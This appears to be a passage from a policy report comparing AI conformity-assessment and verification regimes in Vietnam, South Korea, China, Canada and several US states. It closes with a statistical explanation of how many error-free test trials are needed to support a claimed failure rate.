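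EU providers also classify their own systems, but the EU database doesn't include ordinary chatbots. Vietnam's ministry will probably learn of far more kinds of products, and could compare similar products whose makers classified them differently. If it finds a false declaration, it can order a new classification or suspend use of the system.

The duty to use the portal began before the portal was available. On 5 June 2026, three months after the law took effect, the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins reported that the portal had not been launched and that the government had announced no formal alternative for submitting notifications. The portal is also supposed to publish information about systems, the results of conformity assessments and penalties. Viet An Law, another law firm, notes that systems serving the internal operations of Party, political, defence and security bodies are exempt from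 publication.

### Six systems need a certificate

Article 13 of the law makes conformity assessment a condition for using any high-risk system and requires another assessment after a "significant" change, which the law does not define. Article 13(2) provides two routes. Under point a, an assessment body registered or recognised under Vietnamese law must carry out the assessment. Under point b, the provider may assess the system itself or hire such a body.

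The appendix to Decision 33 marks the route for each system. It puts the column for point b to the left of the one for point a, which makes the table easy to read backwards, but the Vietnamese text of the law in LuatVietnam (2025) confirms which point requires certification. On that reading, six of the 46 systems need a certificate from an assessment body:

- systems that make the final decision on which people and areas benefit from ethnic policies;
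- systems that automatically stop or recover benefits on suspicion of fraud;
- systems that automatically distribute budget funds or other support;
- systems that infer ethnicity, belief or religion for administrative purposes;
- robots that treat a patient's body on a doctor's order, without a health professional confirming each adjustment;
- large-scale biometric identification for public-interest civil cases.

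Providers may assess the other 40 themselves, including systems that drive cars, keep aircraft apart in flight or grade official exams. This count is based on LuatVietnam's English translation of the appendix. A Vietnamese summary in the government newspaper Báo Điện tử Chính phủ, *Danh mục hệ thống trí tuệ nhân tạo có rủi ro cao* (2026), lists the same six sectors and the same total of 31 transport systems but does not give the assessment routes.

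This nearly reverses the EU's priorities. The EU sends many physically dangerous products to notified bodies and lets providers assess most of their own systems that make or influence decisions about people. In Vietnam, five of the six systems that need outside certification would serve public authorities or courts, while the surgical and transport systems that could kill someone can nearly all be self-assessed.

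The contrast is smaller in practice where other laws already require outside approval. Article 13(1) of the AI law adds an assessment under the legislation on technical standards wherever such standards exist, and some of the aviation entries refer to type certification, the approval of an aircraft design. An airline therefore can't assume that an AI collision-avoidance system needs only its maker's own assessment, although that assessment is enough for a product that no other law covers.

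The two healthcare entries could both cover an autonomous surgical robot. The first covers AI in robots that take part in surgery, including fully autonomous ones, and allows self-assessment. The second covers robots that treat a patient's body without confirmation of each adjustment, and requires certification. Since point b applies only to "other" high-risk systems, an autonomous surgical robot would presumably need the certificate, but a manufacturer has a motive to argue that only the first entry applies.

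### What the assessment examines

An assessor or the provider must confirm that the system meets Article 14. The article requires risk management, control over the quality of training and test data, technical documentation, operating logs and a design that lets people supervise and intervene. According to Nam Dương's *How is the high-risk artificial intelligence system managed from May 2026?*, Decree 142 requires the risk-management system to suit the AI system's purpose, scale and risk.

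Most of this resembles the EU's requirements. But Article 14 has no separate requirement for accuracy or robustness, while the EU Act requires an "appropriate" level of both. Managing the risks of an exam-grading program practically requires measuring how often it gives the wrong grade, but a careless provider could describe its procedures at length and say little about its error rate. Tilleke & Gibbins reported that the guidance on assessment methods, which would have to address this, was still pending in June.

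Article 14 of Vietnam's law lets providers explain a system to the authorities without disclosing source code, detailed algorithms or parameters, whereas in the EU a notified body can inspect the model itself as a last resort. Article 28 does oblige companies to give Vietnamese inspectors technical files, logs and training data. Inspectors can also learn a lot from testing a system without seeing its code, though they may still struggle to find out why it fails.

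The certification list may conflict with Article 27 of the law, which provides that AI in public administration does not replace the authority of the responsible official, who must review its results. Four of the six entries that need certification describe systems that take or trigger administrative measures, and the entry on benefit fraud applies only if there is no independent check before the measure takes effect. A system could therefore be on the list because it works in a way that Article 27 does not allow, unless an official's power to reverse the decision afterwards is enough.

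Vietnam's law requires the authorities to inspect a system after it goes into use, both periodically and whenever there are signs of a violation. The EU Act sets no inspection schedule for self-assessed systems, so on paper Vietnam's law provides a stronger check on careless self-assessment, though it does not specify how often the periodic inspections must take place.

### Assessors and deadlines

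Vietnam's law requires assessment bodies to be independent and technically competent, and requires the state to supervise them periodically. It is unclear whether Vietnam has registered or recognised any body to assess AI systems. Without one, nobody can lawfully put the six kinds of system into use after the transition period.

The list may make assessors slow to appear, because public authorities would use most of the systems that need a certificate, and few companies would build an AI testing department for a handful of government contracts. Voluntary assessments of the other 40 could add customers, but a provider that may assess itself has little reason to pay for an outside assessment. Vietnam could instead recognise foreign bodies, since the law encourages mutual recognition of assessment results with other countries. The authorities may also accept results from a regulatory sandbox,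 a supervised trial with real or simulated users, or reduce a participant's duties based on them. Start-ups and smaller companies are to receive help with assessment costs under the law, along with free templates and self-assessment tools.

Decision 33 sets the following dates for listed systems:

| When the system went into use | Healthcare, education and finance | Other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 August 2026 | Comply before 1 September 2027 | Comply before 1 March 2027 |
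| In the six months from 15 August 2026 | Comply before 1 March 2027 | Comply before 1 March 2027 |
| Later | Comply before use | Comply before use |

Therefore, no listed system has reached its deadline yet. Some newer systems have earlier deadlines than older ones. A bank that started using an automatic lending system on 14 August 2026 has until the end of August 2027 to comply, while a bank that started two days later has to comply six months earlier. Older systems may keep running until their deadlines unless the authorities find a risk of serious damage and order them to stop.

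The EU exempts most older systems from assessment until their design changes significantly, but Vietnam only gives them extra time. Companies therefore can't avoid assessment in Vietnam by launching early, but the authorities will have to deal with all existing systems at once.

### Foreign providers and liability

A foreign provider of a high-risk system needs a legal contact point in Vietnam. If the system requires certification, the provider must also have a commercial presence or an authorised representative there. The EU requires an authorised representative from every non-EU provider of a high-risk system. A foreign maker of self-driving software therefore has a lighter duty in Vietnam than in the EU, and an injured person or inspector may have only a contact point to turn to.

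Under Article 29(2), if a high-risk system causes damage despite being managed and used according to the rules, the deployer must compensate the injured person. The deployer can recover the money from the provider or developer only if they have an agreement that allows it. The deployer does not have to pay if the injured person caused the damage entirely on purpose, or if the damage resulted from force majeure or an emergency, unless another law provides otherwise. Tilleke & Gibbins describes this as strict liability even when the provider has fully complied, but the law places the liability on the deployer.

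Under Vietnam's rule, a hospital with a certified robot would have to pay for an injury even if neither it nor the manufacturer could have prevented it. The EU AI Act has no such rule and leaves compensation to other laws. In Vietnam, patients do not have to prove what went wrong inside the software. The rule may also improve the quality of assessments, because a hospital that expects to pay for accidents has good reason to demand test results and a promise of reimbursement before it buys. A large hospital can probably get both, while a small clinic may have to accept the manufacturer's standard contract.

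The rule also applies only to systems on the narrow high-risk list, so someone harmed by a tumour detector, which is not on the list, has to rely on ordinary civil law.

Penalties for breaking the law are less settled. Violations can lead to administrative fines or criminal prosecution, but Article 29 left the details of administrative penalties to the government. Decree 142 contains no schedule of fines, according to *Decree 142/2026/NĐ-CP AI Law Compliance*, a page by AesirX, which sells compliance software. For now, suspension of the system may be the more serious threat.

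### South Korea's high-impact systems

South Korea's AI Basic Act uses the term "high-impact AI" for roughly the same class of systems. The National Assembly passed it in December 2024 and gave companies a year to prepare. A system is high-impact if it is used in one of the areas the act names and may significantly affect or endanger people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights.

Those areas include energy, drinking water, healthcare, medical devices, nuclear facilities, transport, and biometric analysis for criminal investigations. They also include pupil assessment, decisions by public bodies that affect citizens, and evaluations with major consequences for individuals, such as hiring and loan screening. A CV-screening tool and a tumour detector can therefore both be high-impact, unlike in Vietnam. The South Korean government can add areas by decree.

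Article 33 requires operators to review in advance whether their systems are high-impact. An operator that is unsure can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm the status, and the ministry can consult an expert committee before it answers. Asking is optional, and the act has no register of high-impact systems, so a company that wrongly decides that its hiring tool has no significant effect on applicants need not tell anyone. By contrast, an EU provider that claims an exemption must register it in a public database. Unlike the EU procedure, though, the Korean one lets a company get an official answer.

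South Korea's act places its duties on "AI business operators", which are companies that develop AI or offer products or services based on it. An organisation that only uses a finished product, such as a hospital with a diagnostic program, generally counts as a user and has none of these duties. The EU does give such organisations duties, and Vietnam can make them pay compensation.

Under Article 34, the operator of a high-impact system must:

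- draw up and carry out a risk-management plan;
- be able to explain, as far as technically possible, the system's results, the main criteria behind them and the data used to train it;
- draw up and carry out a plan to protect users;
- have people supervise the system;
- keep documents that show what it has done to make the system safe and reliable.

Article 31 also requires operators to tell users in advance that a product or service relies on high-impact AI. A company that has taken equivalent measures under another law can be treated as having met the duties in Article 34, so some makers of medical devices and similar products do not have to do the same work twice.

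A provider that follows the EU's internal control procedure produces many of the same documents, but must also sign a declaration that the system complies before selling it. The Korean operator makes no such declaration. It must put the measures in place and keep the records, but officials may never check either.

### Certification is encouraged but not compulsory

Under Article 30 of the Korean act, an operator that provides high-impact AI "shall endeavour" to obtain verification or certification in advance. The operator must try, but the wording does not support accounts that present certification as compulsory. The act doesn't make a certificate a condition for selling the system, and its penalty provisions include no penalty for lacking one.

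The same is true of impact assessment, an examination of how a system may affect people's fundamental rights. Under Article 35, operators must endeavour to carry one out before they offer a product or service that uses high-impact AI, but they are not obliged to complete it or to have an outsider do it.

Both articles require public bodies that want to use high-impact AI to give priority consideration to products that have a certificate or have undergone an impact assessment. For a company that sells to hospitals or ministries, this requirement may matter more than the duty to make an effort. A company that sells hiring software to private employers gets no such advantage unless its customers start to ask for the same evidence. The ministry can also support voluntary certification schemes, some of which had issued certificates before the act took effect.

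A public buyer's preference for certified products works best if the buyer can learn something about the product from its certificate. If certifiers compete for clients and buyers only check that a certificate exists, companies will look for the cheapest one. The act largely leaves the content of these certificates to the certification schemes.

### Small fines and a year without them

The maximum fine under the AI Basic Act is 30 million won (roughly US$20,000). It applies to three offences: failing to tell users about high-impact or generative AI, failing to appoint a domestic representative when the act requires a large foreign operator to have one, and disobeying an order from the ministry to stop or correct a violation.

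Lacking a risk-management plan is not on that list. If the ministry suspects that a company has neglected its duties under Article 34, it can investigate and order the company to fix the problem, and only a company that ignores the order faces a fine. The EU can fine a provider for breaching its main duties without first ordering it to comply, and its fines can be hundreds of times larger. The Korean fine is a trivial expense for a large technology company, though an order to stop offering a product could be costly.

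The ministry has also announced that it will impose no fines until at least January 2027. During that time it intends to advise companies and to investigate only in exceptional cases, such as a death or a serious violation of human rights. The duties already apply, so a company without a risk-management plan is breaking the law, although it faces little risk of enforcement.

Critics consider the law too weak to protect anyone. Korean civil society groups, including the lawyers' association Minbyun, have objected that it bans no uses of AI and that the "users" it protects are often hospitals, banks and employers. A patient or rejected applicant counts only as a person affected by the system and has few rights under the act. Higher fines would not solve this problem, because affected people would still have no way to find out that a company had neglected its duties.

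The ministry says the light approach gives companies time to prepare and avoids holding back a young industry. This argument has some merit, because small companies need to learn whether their products are high-impact. Early fines for honest misunderstandings could discourage them from asking. The EU postponed its own high-risk rules partly because companies lacked the standards they needed to comply.

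But delaying fines is easier to defend than delaying inspections. The ministry could check a sample of risk-management plans during the first year and publish the common mistakes without fining anyone. If it investigates only after someone has died or suffered a serious violation of their rights, it will end the grace period knowing little about how most companies understand their duties.

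## Laws that rely on state filing, impact assessments or licensed verifiers

China, Canada and several American states regulate AI without the product-style conformity assessment that the EU and Vietnam use. In China, officials review a generative AI service before the public can use it. Canada's federal departments score their own systems on a questionnaire, and the score determines which safeguards each system needs. Colorado will give people rights when software influences an important decision about them. California and Connecticut plan to approve private verifiers that companies may choose to hire. The Chinese and Canadian systems have operated for years, but none of the American ones has started.

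### China reviews generative AI before launch

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, enforces two sets of rules that require a filing for services with "public opinion attributes" or the capacity for "social mobilisation". The first took effect in March 2022 and covers algorithms that recommend, rank or generate content. The second, the Interim Measures on generative AI, took effect in August 2023 and covers services that produce text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China.

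China's filing criterion concerns influence over the public, while the EU's high-risk class concerns danger to health, safety or rights. A chatbot open to everyone generally meets China's criterion, but a CV-screening tool that an employer uses internally does not. A program that looks for tumours in X-rays falls under China's separate rules for medical devices. The filing regime therefore excludes many systems that the EU considers high-risk and covers some that the EU does not.

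For an ordinary algorithm, the company files the algorithm's type, its field of use and a self-assessment report within ten working days of launch. The Interim Measures refer only to this filing and to a security assessment, but in practice the CAC runs a separate, stricter procedure for generative AI. This procedure works much like licensing, because a company waits for a filing number before it opens its service to the public.

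The file for a generative service contains an application form, the security assessment report, the service agreement, the rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The company does the security assessment itself or hires a contractor to do it. The CAC's provincial office then reads the file and tests the model with its own questions, and the central CAC does a further review.

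A technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024, TC260-003, specifies what the company has to test. A national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. Under the 2024 document, the company:

- inspects at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand, of which at least 96% must be acceptable;
- writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, puts at least 1,000 of them to the model and gets acceptable answers to at least 90%;
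- tests the model on questions it should refuse, of which it must refuse at least 95%;
- tests it on harmless questions about sensitive subjects, of which it may refuse at most 5%.

No other regime discussed so far has such precise criteria. Together, the last two thresholds prevent a company from passing by making its model refuse everything. But a model can still pass with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000, and the company writes the questions. The officials' own tests partly offset these weaknesses, though outsiders don't know what those tests contain or how often models fail them.

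The thresholds also mostly test for forbidden content. Eight of the 31 risks concern political offences such as undermining national unity, and nine concern discrimination. Only two concern inaccurate or unreliable answers, mainly in services such as medical information. A filing number is therefore much stronger evidence that a chatbot avoids forbidden subjects than that its medical advice is right.

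The public register lists each service's name, company, province, filing number and date. By the end of 2024, it contained 302 generative services, 238 of them added that year. Products that merely build on a model with a filing number can go through a simpler provincial registration. The older register of algorithms also briefly describes how each one works. Neither register includes test results or unsuccessful filings, so nobody outside the CAC can tell how many applicants fail or what changes applicants had to make.

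### How Canada turns answers into an impact level

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in April 2019. It binds federal departments and affects private companies only indirectly, when they sell software to the government. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it applies to systems that make or support administrative decisions, which are those that can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. A program that only recommends which benefit claims to reject is therefore covered even if an official makes every decision. In Vietnam, by contrast, human approval often takes a system out of the high-risk class.

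A department that wants to use such a program first completes an Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes the current version as a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The risk questions cover, for example, the kind of decision the system makes, how long its effects last, whether the people affected are vulnerable and where the data comes from. The mitigation questions cover what the department has done about these risks, such as consulting outsiders, testing for bias or setting up a way to appeal.

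Each answer carries points, and the raw score is the department's risk points as a percentage of the maximum. If the department earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points, the tool reduces the raw score by 15%. Otherwise, the mitigation answers don't affect the score. A benefits program with a raw score of 55% is at level III, but enough mitigation points would reduce its score to about 47%, which is level II.

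| Level | Score | Expected effect of decisions | Peer review | Final decision | Special approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | Little or none, brief and reversible | None | System or person | None |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | At least one expert | System or person | None |
| III | 51–75% | High, lasting and hard to reverse | At least one expert | Person | Department's top civil servant |
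| IV | 76–100% | Very high, permanent and irreversible | At least two experts | Person | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The level also determines how fully the department must explain its decisions, how it trains staff and whether it needs a backup plan in case the system fails. The boundary between levels II and III matters most, because from level III up the department cannot let software make the final decision. Officials who hope to save labour therefore have an incentive to choose answers that lower their score when it is close to 50%. The mitigation discount adds to this incentive, since a single answer can decide whether the department reaches the 80% needed to qualify.

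Peer review is meant to catch such mistakes. Reviewers can come from another government body, a university, a non-governmental organisation or a specialist company, or the department can instead publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. The Government of Canada's *Guide on peer review* (2024) explains that the department must publish the full review, or a plain-language summary, before the system goes into production. However, the department chooses the reviewer, and level I systems are not reviewed. A department that wrongly rates its system level I therefore also avoids the check most likely to reveal the mistake.

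Publication is another check. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to publish the final results of each assessment on a government website before a system goes into production, and to update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The immigration department, for instance, published its assessment of a tool that sorts visitor-visa applications. The tool can approve an applicant's eligibility in simple cases but leaves every refusal to an officer, and the department rated it level II. A lawyer or journalist who disagrees can see which answers produced that rating, whereas an EU provider would keep its risk analysis for a similar tool in its files.

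*AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) lists the federal police and the departments for employment, transport and veterans among the users of the process, and describes repeated changes to its questions and scoring. By 2025, after six years, the government's open-data portal held only a few dozen assessments, while a register of federal AI that the government released that November listed more than 400 systems. Many of those systems summarise documents or translate text and don't need an assessment, so the gap doesn't measure non-compliance. The directive sets no fines for departments that fail to publish an assessment.

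### Colorado dropped impact assessments

Colorado came closest among American states to copying the EU's idea of a high-risk class. Its 2024 act would have required developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. Deployers would also have had to run a risk-management programme and complete impact assessments. The state postponed the act's start date from February to 30 June 2026.

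The Colorado AI Act never took effect. Industry criticized it heavily, the AI company xAI sued over it, and on 27 April 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's case delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026). The state attorney general must adopt disclosure rules by the same day (Greenberg Traurig, *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*, 2026), so companies may have little time to read them before they apply.

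Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), regulates automated technology that processes personal data and "materially influences" a consequential decision about someone, such as one on a job or a place at school. It expressly counts employees and job applicants who live in Colorado as consumers, and excludes routine academic administration that does not influence such a decision. It is broader than the old law in one respect, because it drops exemptions for some federally regulated companies, according to a summary on the legal news site Mondaq.

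A Colorado employer that uses a CV-screening tool will have to tell applicants about it. If the tool contributes to a rejection, the applicant can get an explanation, correct wrong data and ask for meaningful human review. The employer needs no risk-management programme or impact assessment, and nobody has to test whether the tool rejects older applicants more often. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the specific duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination is gone too, although companies remain liable under existing anti-discrimination law.

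The new law replaces examination of the system with examination of individual decisions. An applicant whose CV the software misread can have the error corrected, which a certificate would not achieve. But an explanation of one rejection, or a complaint about it, rarely reveals a pattern of discrimination. Finding a pattern requires results for many applicants, which the law does not require anyone to compile.

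### California's verifiers, without a duty to use them

Several states have considered licensing private organisations, usually called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to examine AI. The nonprofit Fathom sponsored California's bill and promotes the idea in other states. In its model, the state sets the safety outcomes, competing verifiers develop the technical criteria, and companies choose whether to have their products verified. Supporters hope that specialist verifiers will keep up with the technology better than a legislature or an ordinary government agency could.

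California's SB 813 changed almost completely between 2025 and 2026, as the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. In the 2025 version, the attorney general would have designated private bodies for three years at a time to certify AI models and applications. The bodies' plans would have had to address risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models escaping human control. If a certified system injured someone, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise.

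The January 2026 version removed that presumption and proposed a state commission to oversee the verifiers. By June, the bill also required the commission to write two sets of standards, one for legal compliance and a stricter one for best practice. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not have the expertise to judge standards for medicine, finance, transport and every other field, according to *SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 1 July. In August, lawmakers dropped the commission and its standards as well.

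Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill's remaining provisions on 9 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating verifiers and procedures for suspending them. The agency must consider whether applicants have enough technical staff, manage conflicts of interest and are free from control by the companies they assess. A verifier may accept payment from those companies at market rates, but the payment terms can't depend on the result. Each verifier also sends the agency and the legislature a yearly report summarising its methods.

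The act expressly does not require any company to hire a verifier. It also sets no safety standard for verified systems. Designation will therefore indicate that the state considers the verifier competent, and the meaning of a favourable report will depend on the verifier's method.

A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the wider profession. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from then on anyone who sells or conducts audits of compliance with California's AI rules must be registered. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove auditors from the register. An earlier version would have banned auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The summary of the final law mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit.

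California took this indirect route after several attempts at compulsory audits had failed. The Assembly committee lists bills on advanced models, companion chatbots, health care and automated decisions that at some stage required audits. As of July 2026, none of those requirements had become law. Business groups had argued that the AI auditing profession was "virtually non-existent" and had no common procedures or rules of conduct. The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for deciding who may audit and by what standards. On that view, the two new laws prepare for a later mandate, though they could also produce no more than a register of auditors with few clients.

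In May 2026, Illinois lawmakers passed a bill that would require developers of the most advanced models to undergo annual independent audits if their revenue exceeds $500 million. The bill was awaiting the governor's signature in early July. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the developers it would affect, supported it. A draft federal bill would require licensed verifiers to audit such developers twice a year. Both proposals concern a handful of very large companies and their most powerful models, and would not cover a start-up's hiring tool.

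### The pilot in Connecticut and the bill in Ohio

Connecticut's *Public Act No. 26-15* (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026) allows the Department of Consumer Protection to approve up to five verifiers for a pilot that runs from July 2027 to June 2030. Later in the session, lawmakers replaced this section with provisions that the legislature's summary of the second bill (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026) calls "substantially similar". Participation is voluntary for AI companies.

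Each applicant proposes the risks it will check, the level of risk it considers acceptable and the measurements it will use. The department then fixes the scope and minimum standards in an agreement with the verifier. The verifier must have a procedure for reassessing a verified model when a company makes a material change to it, such as new training data or a new use. The department can withdraw its approval if a verified model causes the type of harm the verifier was checking for and the harm reveals a serious flaw in the verifier's methods.

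The act also requires an evaluation with the University of Connecticut, covering industry participation, effects on innovation and whether the pilot met its targets for preventing harm. This requirement is unusual and welcome, but the evaluation is due by 31 December 2028, eighteen months after the pilot starts. In that time the department has to approve verifiers and the verifiers have to find clients, so few models may have been verified. Serious injuries involving those models will probably be too rare to show whether verification prevented any.

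Ohio's HB 628, introduced in December 2025, would have the attorney general license verifiers for particular risks and, if they wish, particular market segments (Maisva, 2026, *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis*). Verifiers would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry. The bill had committee hearings in March 2026 but was not law when Maisva described it. Virginia has so far only ordered a study of verifiers, according to Fathom.

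### Should verification protect a company in court?

The states differ most in how they reward companies that volunteer for verification. Under Ohio's bill, which offers the strongest reward, courts would presume that a defendant isn't liable if a verified system injures someone or damages property through a risk that the verifier was licensed to check. Connecticut only lets a company present its verification as evidence in private lawsuits over such harm, not in cases the state brings. It also denies this benefit to companies that acted recklessly, misled the verifier or ignored its corrections. In California, an audit that follows a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit.

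Supporters argue that a voluntary scheme needs a reward. Verification costs money, exposes faults and creates documents that an opponent could use in court, so a company that gets nothing in return may choose not to examine its product closely. Fathom calls Connecticut's evidence rule a "meaningful market incentive". Legal protection can also be defended as fair, because a developer that opened its system to qualified experts and corrected what they found has behaved more carefully than one that did neither, and a jury without technical knowledge may have trouble telling the two apart. Protection could also improve safety overall if it led to many more systems being examined.

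The objection is that a company would be paying for legal protection as well as an examination, and could choose the least demanding verifier. Under the Ohio bill, a lenient verifier's approval would give the company the same protection in court as a strict one's, provided both verifiers were licensed for the risk in question. Verifiers that depend on fees would therefore have a reason to compete on leniency. They would also set much of the standard they apply, because a verifier applying for a licence defines the acceptable level of risk in its plan. The attorney general must find that plan adequate before the verifier is licensed.

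The rules for overcoming Ohio's presumption make this worse. Suppose a verified chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice. The patient would have to show, by clear and convincing evidence, that the injury was caused by company misconduct such as acting recklessly, misleading the verifier, hiding a newly discovered risk or ignoring a correction. Carelessness by the verifier is not a listed ground, so the patient could not overcome the presumption if the company honestly followed the instructions of a verifier whose tests were poor.

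Under Ohio's bill, the attorney general must revoke a verifier's licence if a system it verified causes a material harm of the type the verifier was licensed to prevent, though the bill allows a chance to correct the problem where the public interest requires it. A verifier that takes this threat seriously would be strict. But the threat is crude, because even a careful verifier with a hundred clients will probably see an accident eventually. Good verifiers might leave the market if officials applied the rule literally, but the rule would lose its deterrent effect if officials routinely excused accidents. Revocation also would not compensate anyone who was harmed.

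The protection is also less useful than both sides tend to assume. In Ohio and Connecticut it covers physical injury and property damage, so it doesn't help a company that sells hiring or credit software against a discrimination claim. The Ohio Legislative Service Commission expects the state's bill to affect very few civil cases in the near term. For now, requests from customers or insurers may give companies a stronger reason to seek verification than the courts do.

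California's wording seems the better compromise while verifiers have no track record. It lets a careful company show what it did and lets the injured person argue that the audit was superficial. A state could add a presumption later, once it knew how often verified systems caused harm and how much verifiers differed in strictness, but removing one after an industry had come to rely on it would be harder.

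### The seven choices compared

The table compares the laws of the EU, Vietnam, South Korea, China, Canada and the American states on the seven design choices. Colorado has its own column because its law has little in common with the laws on verifiers.

| Choice | EU | Vietnam | South Korea | China | Canada | Colorado | California and Connecticut verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Listed products and uses | 46 listed systems | Named areas, if effects may be significant | Public generative AI that can influence opinion | Federal systems that make or support decisions | Tools that materially influence decisions in named fields | Any system whose maker volunteers |
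| Assessor | Provider or notified body | Provider; outside body for six systems | Operator; outside assessment optional | Provider or contractor, then the state | Department; peer reviewer from level II | None | Private verifier |
| Timing | Before sale and after substantial modification | Before use and after significant change | Review of status in advance; no set assessment | Before launch and after major updates | Before production, then on a schedule | No assessment; rights apply to each decision | When the company chooses |
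| Criteria | General requirements; most standards still drafts | General requirements | General duties | Numerical thresholds, mostly for content | Scored questionnaire | Duties to inform, explain, correct and review | Largely the verifier's own methods |
| Check on the assessor | Designating authorities; inspectors | State registration and inspections | Ministry, if it investigates | Provincial and central officials check the provider's work | Peer reviewers; public scrutiny | Not applicable | State agency |
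| Publication | Database entry, without test reports | Assessment results, on a planned portal | Notice to users | Names, dates and filing numbers | Assessment results and review or summary | Notice and explanation to the person affected | Summary of the verifier's methods |
| Result of failure | No sale; large fines | No use; suspension | Order to correct, then a small fine | No launch; suspension | Department may not start using the system | Action under consumer-protection law | No verification; company may still sell |

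In most of these systems, the organisation with an interest in a favourable result makes the first judgement. It classifies its own product, answers the questionnaire or writes the test questions, and the laws differ mainly in who reviews its work afterwards. Usually nobody reviews this work for a private company's CV-screening tool unless an inspector or a court becomes involved. None of the laws sets a minimum accuracy for such a tool or a maximum difference in results between the groups it ranks. Only China sets numerical pass marks, and they apply to a different kind of product.

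These regimes differ most in what the public can see. Canada's government publishes far more about its own systems than any of these laws requires private companies to publish about theirs, perhaps because government departments have fewer trade secrets and no competitors. The Chinese government has the most direct access to systems before launch but publishes almost nothing it learns.

Rules and institutions have also developed faster than methods of checking. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, used public information to assess how well 24 countries were prepared for risks from the most advanced AI. Most were relatively well prepared in their institutions but weaker in evaluation, verification and accountability. That assessment was not about hiring tools or benefit decisions, but the pattern is similar among the six governments here. Most have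 decided who is responsible for a system, but few have decided how to measure whether it works.

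## What a test or audit can establish about an AI system

An assessor can test an AI system, look inside it or read its maker's records. Each method supports different conclusions, and each has limits that remain even with honest people and good equipment. The limits of testing are the easiest to state, because statisticians can calculate how many trials a claim requires.

### How many clean trials a claim requires

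Suppose an assessor wants to show that a tumour detector misses fewer than 1% of tumours. She runs it on n X-rays that each contain a tumour, and it finds all of them. If its true miss rate were e, its chance of passing one trial would be 1 − e, and its chance of passing n independent trials in a row would be (1 − e)ⁿ. A worse detector would have an even smaller chance. The assessor can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below e if

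(1 − e)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − e), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − e)

For a limit of 1%, the right-hand side is −2.996 / −0.01005, or about 298.1, so the assessor needs 299 trials. Since ln(0.05) is close to −3, n clean trials support a limit of about 3/n.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials required |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
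| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | About 3 billion |

The 95% means that a detector with a miss rate of 1% or more would pass this test at most one time in twenty. It is not the probability that the detector has a miss rate below 1%. A detector that misses only 0.5% of tumours would still fail 78% of the time, because it would miss at least one of the 299. The assessor could decide beforehand to allow one miss, but would then need 473 trials to support the same claim.

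Testing for common failures takes a manageable number of trials. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, notes that AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts for language models, is large enough to test for a 1% rate of harmful answers. For rare catastrophes, Kaur found current test sets too small by several orders of magnitude. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) suggests a partial remedy: proving mathematically that a program works on most inputs and sampling only the rest. If the proof covers 99% of cases, testing needs only a hundredth as many trials. However, such proofs are infeasible for most modern neural networks.

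Testing a sample of inputs, however large, cannot show that a system never fails. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) proves that someone who can only send inputs to an unknown program and read its outputs must try every possible input before declaring it free of failures, because any untried input could cause one. A program with twenty yes-or-no inputs has over a million possible combinations, and a chatbot has far more because it accepts any text.

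Testers can also search for failures deliberately, which in AI is called red-teaming. Kaur calculates how much evidence an unsuccessful search provides. In one example, an attack succeeds 90% of the time against dangerous models and 10% of the time against acceptable ones, and a dangerous model gives a harmful answer to one ordinary test prompt in a thousand. One failed attack is then as reassuring as about 4,400 harmless answers to ordinary prompts. An attack that works equally well on both kinds of model provides no evidence when it fails. Even a good search doesn't measure how often users will encounter a failure, so random trials are still needed alongside it.

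### Small groups need far larger tests

The 299 trials support a claim only about the average failure rate across all cases. Suppose a CV-screening tool is tested for misreading qualifications, and 2% of applicants have foreign diplomas. A random sample of 299 CVs will include about six with foreign diplomas. Six trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above 39% for that group, at 95% confidence. The tool could misread a third of foreign diplomas and still have roughly a one-in-ten chance of passing.

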